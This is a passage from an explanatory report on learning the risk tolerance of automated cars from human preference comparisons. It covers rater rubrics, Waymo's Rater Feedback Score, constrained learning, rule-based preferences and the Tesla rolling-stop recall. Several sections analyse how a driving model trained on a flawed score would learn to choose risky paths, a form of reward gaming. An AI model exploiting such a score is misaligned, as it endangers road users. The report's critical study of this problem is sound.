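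Compared with agents trained on the default reward, the timid agents collided less, overtook less and finished in worse positions. The aggressive agents collided more and left the track more often, but they did not overtake significantly more or finish higher. The researchers chose which versions of each agent to test partly by how strongly they showed the intended style, which probably widened these differences.

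### When a learner ignores the minority

The new method is meant to cope with mislabelled pairs. The Bradley–Terry penalty grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer, so a few bad labels can hold back the weights. In the new method, the penalty for one pair is

1 − tanh(score of the preferred clip − score of the other)

Tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, so the loss on a pair is at most 2, and a pair that the model gets badly wrong hardly affects the weights. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit of a very steep tanh, wrong labels don't change the best reward as long as they make up less than half the labels for each pair.

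That is useful when the minority is careless but could be harmful when the minority is right. Suppose 69 in 100 raters prefer the motorway clip with the 20-metre gap, and the 31 who object judge the danger better. The Bradley–Terry model fits a score difference of 0.8, which partly reflects their objection. Under the new penalty, a larger difference is always slightly better, so only other features of training limit it. The method would magnify a majority's excessive caution in the same way.

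A racing game is a limited guide to road driving, partly because its collisions injure nobody. Collisions are also frequent enough to appear in the videos, so the experts did not have to estimate the chance of a crash they never saw. And the experts sorted races by style rather than by which one they would want to ride in. The change in the collision weight therefore shows how strongly labels can affect an objective, but it is no evidence about people who misjudge risk.

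### How Waymo's raters mark a path

Waymo asks its raters about quality instead of style. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each, chosen because they contain something rare, such as a falling scooter or a flock of birds on the road. Automatic rules selected 0.1% of the distance in a sample of 6.4 million miles, and people kept about 30% of that.

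For each rated scene, a rater first finds the moment when the car has to make a decision. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows them to about a dozen that differ in speed and direction. The rater picks three, at least one of which must be a good response, and marks each from 0 to 10. Every path starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault:

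| Fault | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Safety: a collision, a near miss or another unsafe condition | 2 |
| Legality: a breach of traffic law | 2 |
| Reaction time: a late response | 2 |
| Braking: sudden, unnecessary or overly cautious braking | 1 |
| Efficiency: hesitation, needless lane changes or over-reaction | 1 |

Experts assign these marks by deducting points from 10. Suppose a cyclist is ahead and the opposite lane will soon be clear. A path that waits and then passes with plenty of room keeps all 10 points. A path that passes at once and comes too close to the cyclist loses 2 points for safety and scores 8. A path that stays behind long after the lane has cleared, and also brakes for no reason, loses 1 point for each fault and also scores 8.

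The near miss and the dithering therefore get the same score. When a path has several faults, raters may deduct extra points at their discretion, so a path that hit the cyclist because it reacted late could score well below the 6 points left after the listed deductions. Without extra deductions, even a path with all five faults would keep 2 points. The scores of the most dangerous paths thus depend on a rater's own sense of severity, which written criteria were supposed to make less important.

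A system that maximised these marks directly would take large risks. Hesitating loses 1 point and a safety fault loses 2, so going ahead would score better on average whenever the chance of a fault was below 50%. In the motorway example, by contrast, the penalty for a crash was 10,000 times the value of the time saved. The rubric is reasonable for marking what happened in a scene, but its two-to-one ratio is a poor guide to how much risk to take.

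Unlike ordinary raters, Waymo's raters can move back and forth through the recording and see how each path fits with what other road users did next, so they do not have to judge closing times by eye. However, hindsight can lead them to favour too much risk. If a path slows for a parked van and no child runs out from behind it, a rater can easily call the braking unnecessary, although slowing was the right choice at the time.

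The recording can also bias raters towards cautious paths, because other road users in it reacted to what Waymo's car did, not to the path being rated. If Waymo's car waited to merge and the driver behind kept going, a path that merges earlier will appear to cause a collision, although the other driver might have slowed down.

### Turning three marks into a score

A new driving model will rarely propose exactly one of the three marked paths, so Waymo uses a formula, the Rater Feedback Score, to give it credit for coming close:

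1. The formula compares the model's path with each marked path after three and five seconds. Around each marked position it places a box that extends 4 metres ahead and behind and 1 metre to each side at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. The boxes shrink at low speed, to half that size below 1.4 metres per second.
2. A model whose position falls inside the box gets the full mark for that path.
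3. Outside the box, the mark falls quickly. If the error is 1.25 times the allowed distance, the excess is 0.25 and the mark is multiplied by 0.1 to the power 0.25, or 0.56. At twice the allowed distance, only a tenth of the mark remains.
4. The formula keeps the best result among the three paths at each time, averages the two times and raises anything below 4 to 4.

For example, if a car starts at 12 metres per second, the boxes have their full size. Suppose the best path has a mark of 10 and the other two are too far away to matter. The model's car keeps to the correct line but drives faster than that path, so it is 5 metres too far forward after three seconds and 7 metres after five. At three seconds, 5 metres is 1.25 times the limit, which gives 5.6. At five seconds, the car is still inside the box, which gives 10. The score is the average, 7.8.

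The boxes allow for more than one good way to drive, but they are large compared with following distances. Suppose the best path follows another car at 12 metres per second with a gap of 12 metres, a headway of 1 second. A model could be 4 metres closer after three seconds and 7 metres closer after five and still earn the full score of 10. Its headway would have shrunk to about 0.4 seconds, and its raters would probably have rejected gaps that small.

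The penalty is also the same in both directions, so a car 5 metres too far back loses as many points as one 5 metres too far forward. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a cyclist approaches from the left and the model loses points for driving much more slowly than the best path. In the earlier headway calculation, large errors towards risk are far worse than equal errors towards caution. The Rater Feedback Score captures that difference only if one of the other marked paths represents the dangerous option.

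The floor of 4 limits the penalty for disasters. Suppose a model can choose between a safe path that always scores 7 and a risky one that scores 10 with a probability of 60% and otherwise ends in a collision that raters would score 0. The risky path would average 6.0 without the floor, but the floor raises each 0 to a 4 and the average to 7.6. A model trained on this score would therefore learn to choose the risky path.

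Xu and colleagues checked the score by showing that it rises when a model gets additions such as training on rare scenes or views from more cameras. With all these additions, their baseline's score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. They also found that closeness to the recorded human path was only loosely related to the score. These are sensible checks that the score reflects driving ability, but they do not show whether higher-scoring models crash less.

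### Models trained on the score

Developers soon began to train models on the score itself. Poutine, a model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, used the score as its reward in reinforcement learning and reached 7.99 on test scenes whose ratings Waymo keeps private. AutoVLA, a similar model, used closeness to the recorded path as its reward and reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference in how much the two models gained from reinforcement learning mainly to the choice of reward. However, the two models also learned from different data, and a third, HMVLM, scored 7.74 without reinforcement learning.

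Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, report the highest published result so far, 8.135, up from the previous best of 8.079. *SWIFT* and *NativeDrive*, both from November 2026, scored 8.005 and 7.86.

Seo and Joa started from a model, Alpamayo 1.5, whose written reasoning is sometimes wrong. They left the model unchanged and trained a small controller that sets how strongly the reasoning influences the path at each of ten steps. To measure how good a setting was, they applied it for one step, let the model finish the path and recorded the score.

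The controller learned from 120 scenes with published expert ratings. On 358 other scenes, it raised the average score from 8.24 to 8.30. When the researchers instead retrained the part of the model that produces the path, using the score as a reward, the average fell to 8.19. Training on expert ratings doesn't guarantee better ratings in new scenes, at least with so few examples.

In the same article's simulated driving test, at-fault collisions fell from 13 to 7 in 300 scenes. But the controller in this test had learned from the distance to recorded human driving, not from raters' marks, so the result can't show that a higher Rater Feedback Score means fewer collisions.

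An average of 8.1 can also hide serious failures. A model that scored 8.6 in nine scenes out of ten and the minimum of 4 in the tenth would average 8.14. A developer who relied on these ratings for safety would need to examine the worst scenes separately and decide how much weight to give the ratings relative to comparisons made by laypeople.

### Cars that adapt to one driver

In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a car should suit the person in it, whereas a single score assumes that good driving is the same for everyone. They recorded 30 people driving 20 scenarios in a simulator and gave each a questionnaire about their background and driving habits. Their system learns to connect a person's profile with how that person drives, and it also responds to remarks such as "I'm late for work".

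The system responds to a remark by changing its reward, which is a weighted sum of terms for safety, efficiency and comfort. The safety term adds to the reward only while time to collision stays above a threshold. A language model reads the remark and a description of the scene and proposes the threshold, the preferred speed and the weight of each term. The researchers set upper limits for these numbers, and experts review them. An aggressive remark lowers the threshold and raises the weight on efficiency.

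On a driving benchmark that ended each route at the first collision, the style of the remarks made a clear difference:

| Style of instruction | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Average speed | Average gap | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 79.5 | 67% | 7.7 m/s | 26 m | 27 s |
| Neutral | 82.0 | 71% | 6.3 m/s | 28 m | 41 s |
| Conservative | 82.7 | 72% | 6.2 m/s | 30 m | 47 s |

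Aggressive instructions cut travel time by over 40% compared with conservative ones, while the share of successful routes fell by about four percentage points. Wang and colleagues treat this as a small loss. But a passenger who says "I'm late" has not agreed to one more failed route in every 24, and probably doesn't know that the remark changes a safety threshold. A passenger could reasonably accept a known increase in risk to arrive sooner, but the system would have to tell them the size of the increase first.

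Most of the loss seems to come from changing the weights. When the weights were fixed, aggressive instructions still loosened the time-to-collision threshold, but the driving score was 82.2, about the same as for the other styles. A developer could therefore let passengers change speed and smoothness but keep the weight on safety fixed, though the styles would then differ less noticeably.

The averages may hide large effects on some people. Wang and colleagues give separate results for four drivers. In emergency braking, the aggressive instruction lowered one driver's score from 95 to 84, while the others lost two points or less. Each score comes from only three routes, so the large drop could be chance. Aggressive instructions may also do the most harm when the system has already learned a fast style, although another fast driver lost less than one point.

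Ten evaluators compared recordings of drivers with the system's imitations of them and rated the resemblance at around 8 out of 10. The system can therefore copy a driver's style, but people may not want it to. The students Basu and colleagues tested mostly preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did.

### Rolling stops as a setting

Tesla offered a choice of this kind on public roads. In October 2020 it released software for its "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" system that could take a car through an all-way stop junction without stopping, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for this "rolling stop". The first was that the function had to be enabled in the system's profile settings. The car also had to have sufficient visibility and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, and every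 road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Raters might well have approved of this behaviour, though nothing in the recall report suggests that Tesla learned it from comparisons. Suppose a rolling stop saves 2.4 seconds, which is worth two units at the rate in the motorway example. Raters who see an empty junction and no danger would choose the rolling stop over a full stop about 88% of the time. A reward model trained on their choices would then score rolling stops above full stops whenever the junction looked empty, and its test for an empty junction might be less strict than Tesla's seven conditions.

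Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss a function that let its cars enter junctions with stop signs without stopping. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars and turn the function off with a software update. It knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths related to the function, but acknowledged in the recall report that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. NHTSA (2022) described the problem as a failure to stop at a stop sign.

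The absence of known crashes is hard to interpret because the report does not give the number of rolling stops the cars made. By the 3/n rule, 3 million rolling stops without a crash would show that the risk per stop was below one in a million. That is only about 56 stops per car, which seems possible over 15 months, although some owners joined late or never switched the function on. The setting may therefore have been fairly safe in the conditions that Tesla allowed. But the people a mistake would have hurt, such as a pedestrian the cameras missed, had no say in its use, and the law already required a full stop. To avoid repeating this case, a developer who wanted to learn from preferences could treat such laws as constraints that no comparison can override.

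Tesla committed to keeping rolling stops disabled in all later software. Selectable driving profiles remain common, and Wang and colleagues say drivers usually choose among a few preset modes such as "sport", "comfort" or "eco". These modes can still change how much risk a car takes without breaking any traffic law, for example by making it follow the car ahead more closely.

NHTSA has since turned to violations that no driver would knowingly choose. It opened an investigation of about 2.88 million Teslas after reports that cars with Full Self-Driving engaged had broken traffic laws, including by running red lights (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). The agency told Tesla it would assess how well the system detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). Counting violations has been slow. Tesla told the agency that keyword searches returned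 many unrelated items, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some answers to 23 February 2026.

A car that runs a red light because it failed to detect the light has a different fault from one whose settings permit a rolling stop, and changing the driver's preferences would not fix the detection failure. A profile that favours speed could still contribute to the violation, because it leaves less time to correct a late detection. To find out whether it does, investigators would need to know which profile was active at each violation and how far drivers had travelled in each profile on similar roads.

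## Methods for combining lay comparisons with expert and outcome signals

A developer who has both lay comparisons and expert ratings must decide how much weight to give each. Lay comparisons are cheap to collect, so there will usually be far more of them, and pooling all the answers lets the lay group largely determine the result. The right weight for each group depends on both its size and how biased it is.

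### How much weight to give each group

Suppose the best headway for motorway traffic is 2.05 seconds, as in the earlier example. The developer varies the headway until each rater chooses each of the two clips equally often, which gives one preferred headway per rater. The answers of 10,000 lay raters have a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds and a shared bias of −0.4 seconds. The answers of 50 experts have a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds and no bias.

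1. The lay average has a random error of 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005 seconds, but its bias remains 0.4 seconds. Its expected squared error is 0.4² + 0.005² = 0.160.
2. The expert average has a random error of 0.4/√50 = 0.057 seconds, so its expected squared error is 0.0032.
3. If the lay average has weight w and the expert average has weight 1 − w, the combined squared error is 0.160w² + 0.0032(1 − w)².
4. This is lowest at w = 0.0032/(0.160 + 0.0032), or about 2%.

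Pooling all 10,050 answers would instead give the lay raters 99.5% of the weight and produce a target of 1.65 seconds. In the headway example, that target would raise the chance of a crash from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 9,000. One expert's answer is typically off by 0.4 seconds, the same error as the lay average, so a single expert tells the developer as much as all 10,000 lay raters.

The result changes a great deal with the assumed biases:

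| Lay bias | Expert bias | Best weight on the lay average | Typical error of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 s | none | 2% | 0.06 s |
| −0.05 s | none | 56% | 0.04 s |
| none | none | 99% | 0.005 s |
| −0.4 s | −0.2 s | 0% | 0.21 s |
| −0.4 s | +0.2 s | 34% | 0.04 s |

In the fourth row, both groups want gaps that are too short. The lay answers don't help set the target, and following the experts still leaves the car 0.2 seconds too close. This case is plausible because driving instructors judged the risk of traffic violations only slightly better than ordinary drivers did. In the last row, the experts are too cautious and the two groups' errors partly cancel, but a developer who knew both biases could subtract them.

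Usually nobody knows the lay bias. If the experts are unbiased, the developer can estimate it by subtracting the expert average from the lay average. But correcting the lay average by that estimate just gives the expert average, so the lay answers add no information about the right headway overall.

Lay comparisons can still show how the right headway varies between situations. Suppose half of each group judges dry roads and half judges wet ones. The estimate of the extra gap needed in the wet has a random error of 0.01 seconds for lay raters and 0.11 seconds for experts, and a bias that is equal in both conditions cancels out. The developer could therefore take the overall level from experts and the differences between situations from lay raters. This fails if the bias changes with the situation, as it may in fog, where people in a simulator felt safest close behind the car ahead.

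### Rules before preferences

With any weighting, a strong enough preference can override a safety requirement. Another approach uses comparisons to choose only among manoeuvres that obey the rules. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024) developed such a method in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, with the rolling stop as their example.

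They write traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. Their stop-sign rule is

◇□(x − x_stop ≥ 0 ∧ v = 0) ∧ □(v ≥ 0)

Here x is the car's position, x_stop is the sign's position and v is the speed. The symbol ◇ means "eventually", □ means "always" and ∧ means "and". The car must at some point stop in the permitted area and stay stopped, and it must never reverse.

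Each trajectory gets a score for the margin by which it satisfies the rules. For a single condition, the score is that margin, which is negative if the car breaks the condition. A rule built with "and" or "always" gets the lowest score among its parts, while one built with "eventually" gets the highest. The comparisons are used to set positive weights that multiply these scores.

Two rules require a car to stop before a line and stay under a speed limit, and a car's score is the smaller of its two weighted margins. Car A stops 1 metre short of the line and stays 2 metres per second under the limit. Car B stops 2 metres short and stays 1.2 metres per second under. With both weights set to 1, A scores 1 and B scores 1.2. If the weight on speed falls to 0.4, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.48, so the order reverses. Car C stops 0.1 metres past the line, and its score is negative for any positive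 weights because multiplying by a positive number cannot change the sign of that margin.

A rule-breaking trajectory therefore never outranks a compliant one. If a rater prefers a rolling stop to a full stop, no set of weights can reproduce that answer, so the learning algorithm chooses weights that match as many of the other answers as possible. A requirement that speed be exactly zero can't be met by a larger or smaller margin, so the researchers replaced it with a signal that is plus infinity when the car has stopped and minus infinity otherwise.

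In a pilot with two simulated scenarios, eight people aged 25 to 35 compared 50 pairs of trajectories in each. Every trajectory obeyed the rules. The learners trained on 35 pairs and predicted the other 15:

| Method | Correct predictions, stop sign | Correct predictions, pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with learned weights | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine (a standard classifier) | 76.7% | 88.7% |

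The guarantee did not appear to reduce accuracy, though eight people are too few to show that one method predicts better than another. The researchers also used one participant's answers to test how each method ranked legal stops against illegal ones. The Bradley–Terry model ranked the legal stop higher in 40% of pairs and the classifier in 31%, because neither had been trained on illegal stops. After training on 50 such pairs, those rates rose to 87% and 100%. A developer could get the same protection by attaching a separate legality check to any reward model, but a single formula is easier to build into the software that plans the car's path.

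The guarantee depends on how well the rules are chosen. A rule against collisions would not stop the car from following at 0.8 seconds, because the motorway clip ends without a collision. A rule requiring a two-second gap would, but someone has to choose that threshold. The rules also don't prevent too much caution, because a car that stops at the sign and stays there satisfies the formula.

A less obvious problem arises when every available path breaks some rule. All the scores are then negative, and the learned weights determine which violation counts as least bad. With a weight of 1 on stopping and 0.4 on speed, exceeding the limit by 1 metre per second scores −0.4 and stopping half a metre past the line scores −0.5, so the car would speed. But the people whose comparisons set those weights compared legal trajectories and were never asked to choose between violations.

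Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, extend the method to rankings and demonstrations. They warn that assuming users prefer safe options can be dangerous when users cannot reliably judge safety. The earlier method searched for weights by random sampling or small adjustments, and could miss the best ones. The new method removes the parts of a formula that cannot affect the score, then takes logarithms to turn products of weights and margins into sums. A standard solver can then find the weights that match the most answers. This improves the fit to people's preferences, but the sign of the score still provides the protection against rule-breaking. They tested the method on robot navigation and Formula 1 data, not on road driving.

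### Limiting the expected cost of crashes

Rules are awkward for dangers that increase gradually. A two-second rule treats 1.9 seconds as a violation and 2.1 as fine, though the risks are nearly equal. Constrained reinforcement learning limits the risk itself:

maximise expected preference reward, subject to expected crash cost ≤ η

where η is the limit. The learner usually enforces it with a multiplier λ, an extra penalty on crashes. If the policy exceeds the limit, λ rises. If the policy is well within the limit, λ falls, eventually to zero.

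In the headway example, suppose the limit is 1 crash in 20,000. Raters who perceive a tenth of the true risk want a headway of 0.90 seconds, and from their comparisons the reward model learns a crash penalty of 1,000 units instead of 10,000. During training, λ rises to 9,000, which makes up the difference and gives the correct headway of 2.05 seconds without the developer having to know how badly the raters misjudged the risk.

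Raters who exaggerate the risk tenfold want a gap of 3.20 seconds. That gap already meets the crash limit, so λ stays at zero and the car keeps its overlong gap. A crash limit corrects only errors that make the car drive too riskily. To correct excessive caution, the developer would also need a progress requirement, such as a maximum waiting time at junctions.

The developer still needs an accurate estimate of crash risk. If a simulator estimates half the true risk, the car will follow 0.35 seconds too closely, as it would if it learned from raters who perceived half the risk. A limit on average risk can also allow dangerous behaviour in particular situations. A car could run a 1 in 1,000 risk on 4% of its drives and still meet an average of 1 in 20,000 by keeping the risk on the others to about 1 in 96,000. Separate limits for merging, following and junctions would prevent some of this.

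A developer could base the limit on outcomes, such as the crash rate of human drivers on similar roads. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, instead let the user's risk preference set it. A user has a risk level between 0 and 100%, and hand-written rules combine this with traffic density to give a cost limit between 0 and 0.1:

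| User's risk level | Limit in dense traffic | Limit in medium traffic | Limit in light traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Small | Small | Medium |
| Neutral | Small | Medium | Large |
| Aggressive | Medium | Large | Large |

The categories overlap, so the software blends neighbouring rules. For example, a risk level of 45% in fairly light traffic gives a limit of 0.0595. Besides crashes, the cost being limited counts predicted collisions, being blocked beside another vehicle and pointless turns, so this limit does not mean a 6% chance of a crash. A user choosing "aggressive" could hardly know what risk that meant. The researchers wrote the rules from their own knowledge, without asking drivers about their preferences. The article's text gives an aggressive user in light traffic a small limit, but its table of rules gives a large one.

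In 400 simulated merges in dense traffic, the full system collided about once (0.3%), while the same learner without safety constraints collided about four times (1.0%). The average cost, which is less subject to chance, fell from 0.44 to 0.02. The constraint alone reduced it to 0.23, and most of the remaining improvement came from a shield that predicts the result of each action and replaces dangerous ones, usually with braking.

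Loosening the limit brought little benefit. Li and colleagues tried limits of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, and 0.01 gave both the lowest average cost and the highest reward. If this holds on real roads, an aggressive setting would expose people to more risk without helping them merge any better. It would also bring the user's misjudgement of risk back into the system through the constraint meant to guard against it.

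### Scoring paths by their outcomes

Outcome signals can also replace the rater in a comparison. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator to decide which of two paths is better. It then trains with direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model and makes the preferred path more likely relative to the rejected one.

The simulator plays each path forward for four seconds and calculates

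score = no at-fault collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort)/12

Each term lies between 0 and 1, and a collision reduces the whole score to zero. The researchers consider 1,024 candidate paths and label as preferred the one with the best combination of safety score and similarity to the human driver's path. Among the paths with a safety score below 0.3, they label the one most similar to the human's as rejected. These pairs focus on paths that look reasonable but are dangerous, which a lay rater is most likely to approve by mistake.

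The results on NAVSIM, the benchmark of recorded traffic, show why the human signal is still useful:

| Training signal | No at-fault collision | Stays on the road | Progress | Time to collision | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paths only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| Simulator scores only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Both, then safety pairs | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

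The model trained only on simulator scores drove aggressively. It lost about twice as many points for at-fault collisions as the model that copied people, but its overall score was higher because it stayed on the road and made more progress. Choosing between them by overall score alone would have favored the model with the larger collision penalty.

The formula also gives the same score, 7/12, to a path that makes full progress but fails the time-to-collision test and to one that passes the test without moving. Because it relies on time to collision, it would not penalise the dangerous 20-metre gap in motorway clip A. Lay raters would make the same mistake, so their agreement with the simulator would not show that the gap was safe.

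In a second benchmark, where the car's actions affect what happens next, the model completed 30.6% of routes successfully, barely more than an older system's 30.0%. Its comfort score was 27, compared with 46 for the most comfortable rival. Passengers can judge comfort well, so lay comparisons might help most with that.

A score that treats every crash-free path alike also cannot distinguish a wide margin from a lucky escape. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, propose a continuous score from 0 to 1, FutureRisk, calculated after the event from how closely and for how long a car approached danger. It starts from the time a driver would need to avoid a collision:

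time needed = reaction time + closing speed/available braking + a margin for uncertainty

A neural network can adjust the typical value of this time to suit the situation, but only to between half and double the formula's value. Another part of the network estimates when a collision or a hard evasive manoeuvre will occur, and the score combines the two.

When one trajectory ended in a collision and another did not, FutureRisk gave the collision trajectory the higher score 79% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the best alternative tested. It is less good at ranking crash-free trajectories. Its scores had a correlation of 0.28 with how hard somebody had to brake or swerve, compared with 0.36 for a much simpler formula, though FutureRisk did better than that formula on a second dataset.

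Some of its results would be troubling in a training signal. In one scene, a car that came within 3.4 metres of another without touching it scored 0.975, while a different system's car that collided scored 0.962. That scene accounted for almost all of the difference between the two systems' average scores. In another test, Luo and colleagues moved a colliding car's path sideways by up to 6 metres, until it had ample clearance, and the score changed by only 0.19. They consider the smooth change an advantage over measures that jump, but training a policy on this score might only weakly favour the clear path. They acknowledge that fine-grained risk has no unique ground truth.

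### Models that have hardly seen a crash

An automated car can also estimate outcomes with a world model, which generates a video of what would happen if the car took a proposed path. These models learn mostly from recordings in which nothing went wrong, much like drivers who have tailgated for years without a crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests how this affects their predictions.

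In a test on 100 real crash videos, each model had to continue the scene from half a second before impact. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, predicted a collision in only 9% and 12% of cases. In the rest, the car often slowed despite instructions to continue, or the other vehicle matched its speed so the gap never closed. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished. A new model, trained on roughly equal amounts of ordinary driving and material from an accident dataset, predicted the collision in 86% of cases.

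The new model also chose better paths than Vista. The researchers selected 200 scenes in which two planners disagreed and only one succeeded. Using Vista to choose between the planners' paths gave an average NAVSIM score of 0.637, and using the new model gave 0.783. Perfect choices would have scored 0.959.

They then drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy in six trials. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model chose to brake in all 30 decisions, while Vista chose to keep driving in 21. Before the dummy moved, Vista always chose correctly to keep driving, while the new model chose to brake too early in 3 of 30 decisions. The trials were few and at low speed, but the difference is large and the new model's errors were cautious ones.

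Adding crashes to the training data can cause excessive caution, though. The new model predicted a collision in 8% of harmless clips from the accident dataset, compared with 2% for the older models. At that rate, if 1 in 10,000 situations were about to end in a crash, the new model would give about 930 false alarms for every correct one. On a separate set of routine clips, no model's false-alarm rate exceeded 1%, but even a 1% rate would mean over 100 false alarms for each correct one. The model may be useful for choosing between two paths, but the share of its generated futures that contain a crash is not a crash probability, so a developer could not use it directly to enforce a limit of 1 in 20,000.

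### Training and testing the raters

If raters judged more accurately, their answers would need less correction. Taieb-Maimon's on-road experiment suggests that drivers can learn to keep a headway stated in seconds if they practise with feedback. In the weighting example, training that cut the lay bias from −0.4 to −0.1 seconds would raise the best weight on the lay average from 2% to 24%.

The developer could also state the crash risk beside each clip, for example that ten of 20,000 cars driven with a 0.9-second gap would hit the car ahead, compared with one at 2.05 seconds. If raters believed the figures, their choices would show their risk tolerance. A rater who perceives a tenth of the risk wants a gap 1.15 seconds too short. If that rater moved only halfway towards the stated figure on a logarithmic scale, the gap they want would still be 0.58 seconds too short. The figures also have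 to be right, because a wrong one would give every rater the same false belief. Generated videos of what might happen next have the same weakness, because a model like Vista would repeatedly show dangerous gaps ending safely.

The developer can check how well raters judge risk by using test pairs whose crash risk is known from simulation. Each pair must trade risk against time, and raters compare the options using fixed points (one per second saved, minus 10,000 for a crash) so that their personal values don't affect the test.

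Suppose each rater sees ten pairs that offer a 1-second or a 2-second headway, and passes by choosing the longer gap at least seven times. If answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, as in the earlier examples:

| Fraction of the true risk perceived | Chance of choosing the longer gap in one pair | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 60% |
| 1 | 92% | 99% |

The test would remove the worst raters but let through most of those who perceive half the risk. It would also pass anyone who always picks the cautious clip. In some pairs, the right answer should therefore be the bolder clip, such as a quick merge that looks alarming but is very unlikely to cause a crash. Answers from raters who fail may still be useful if the developer can model their bias.

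Raters can also give reasons. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) presents DROPJ, a method in which people choose between two clips of a simulated racing car and say whether safety was the reason. A preference based on safety can be labelled 1, and any other preference 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 1.1 between the clips fits a label of 0.75 best, whereas a larger difference always fits a label of 1 better. In experiments with real users, the safety reasons made the car drive more safely, but it sometimes performed worse.

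This would considerably change the result for the motorway clips. Suppose 69 of 100 raters prefer the 20-metre gap because it saves time, and the other 31 reject it as unsafe. The average label for the short gap is 0.69 × 0.75, or about 0.52, and its score advantage falls from 0.8 to 0.07, so the minority almost cancels out the majority. That is an improvement if the minority judges the danger better, but it would make the car too cautious if the same 31 people were alarmed by a harmless merge. The racing game experiments do not show whether raters can give good reasons about a risk they have to estimate, because the dangers in the game were grass, potholes and other cars, which people could see.

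### What a crowd agrees on

People who want different things from a drive may still agree about safety, and a learner could look for that agreement. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) assume that each person's reward is the sum of two parts:

reward = personal goals + shared safety penalty

The shared part of the reward is a large penalty for any unsafe action and zero otherwise. The paper proves that if this penalty outweighs any personal goal, everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one, and a reward model with unlimited data learns the same preference.

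This reward model also learns people's personal goals, especially those of whoever supplies the most data. To avoid this, the method learns a range of behaviours that match different people's preferences. For a new task, it chooses among them to earn the task's reward. If nobody in the crowd approves of an unsafe action, none of the behaviours should include it.

In six simulated control tasks, the method cut safety violations to 2–3% of those of a system that pursued only the task, and kept about 92% of the task performance of a system that knew the true safety penalty. Adding the crowd's reward model directly to the task reward, with equal weights, cut violations to 5% and kept 82% of task performance. The method also worked better when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others.

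However, no people took part. The researchers generated the labels from the same safety penalty that they later used to judge the result, so the simulated crowd was right about safety by design. Violations increased when they flipped some labels at random, but random flips don't simulate a bias that people share.

The method cannot tell whether a judgment of risk that everyone shares is correct, because the comparisons would look the same either way. If everyone underestimates the danger of a 20-metre gap, the learned behaviours will all include close following, and the car may be unable to keep a longer gap even when the new task rewards it. If everyone fears a harmless merge, the car will treat merging as unsafe. The assumed penalty also divides actions into safe and unsafe, which suits driving into a wall better than choosing a following gap, where risk changes gradually.

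A developer could still use agreement to choose which behaviours to check, comparing those on which raters agree most strongly with crash and near-crash records from similar traffic. If raters all approve of a behaviour that often precedes crashes, or all reject one that rarely does, they may share an error. Common behaviours would be the easiest to check, because the records contain enough examples of them.

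### Who sets the limit

The main objection to all these corrections is that they replace the raters' risk tolerance with somebody else's. In the headway example, choosing a limit on crash risk amounts to choosing how bad a crash is relative to lost time:

| Highest acceptable chance of a crash | Headway | Implied penalty for a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.35 s | 2,500 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 2.05 s | 10,000 |
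| 1 in 100,000 | 2.85 s | 50,000 |

We cannot determine from crash records which row is right. Experts may know the chance of a crash better than lay raters do, but that does not entitle them to decide how much time avoiding one is worth. The two-second rule and the weights in the NAVSIM formula contain similar but less visible choices.

The objection is correct, but a limit is still less arbitrary than an uncorrected reward model, whose crash penalty mixes people's values with their mistaken beliefs about risk. People can debate a stated limit openly, and investigators can later check whether the car met it.

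Passengers, manufacturers and regulators could each claim the right to decide how much risk a car may take. Passengers bear some of the risk and receive most of the benefit, but people in other cars and on foot also bear risk and don't get to choose it. A manufacturer knows its system best, but it gains from selling cars that feel quick. There is therefore a strong case for a public authority to set at least the maximum risk.

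In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is deliberately set above the safety of the average driver, but it does not specify a crash rate, and no database separates the crashes of careful and competent drivers from everyone else's.

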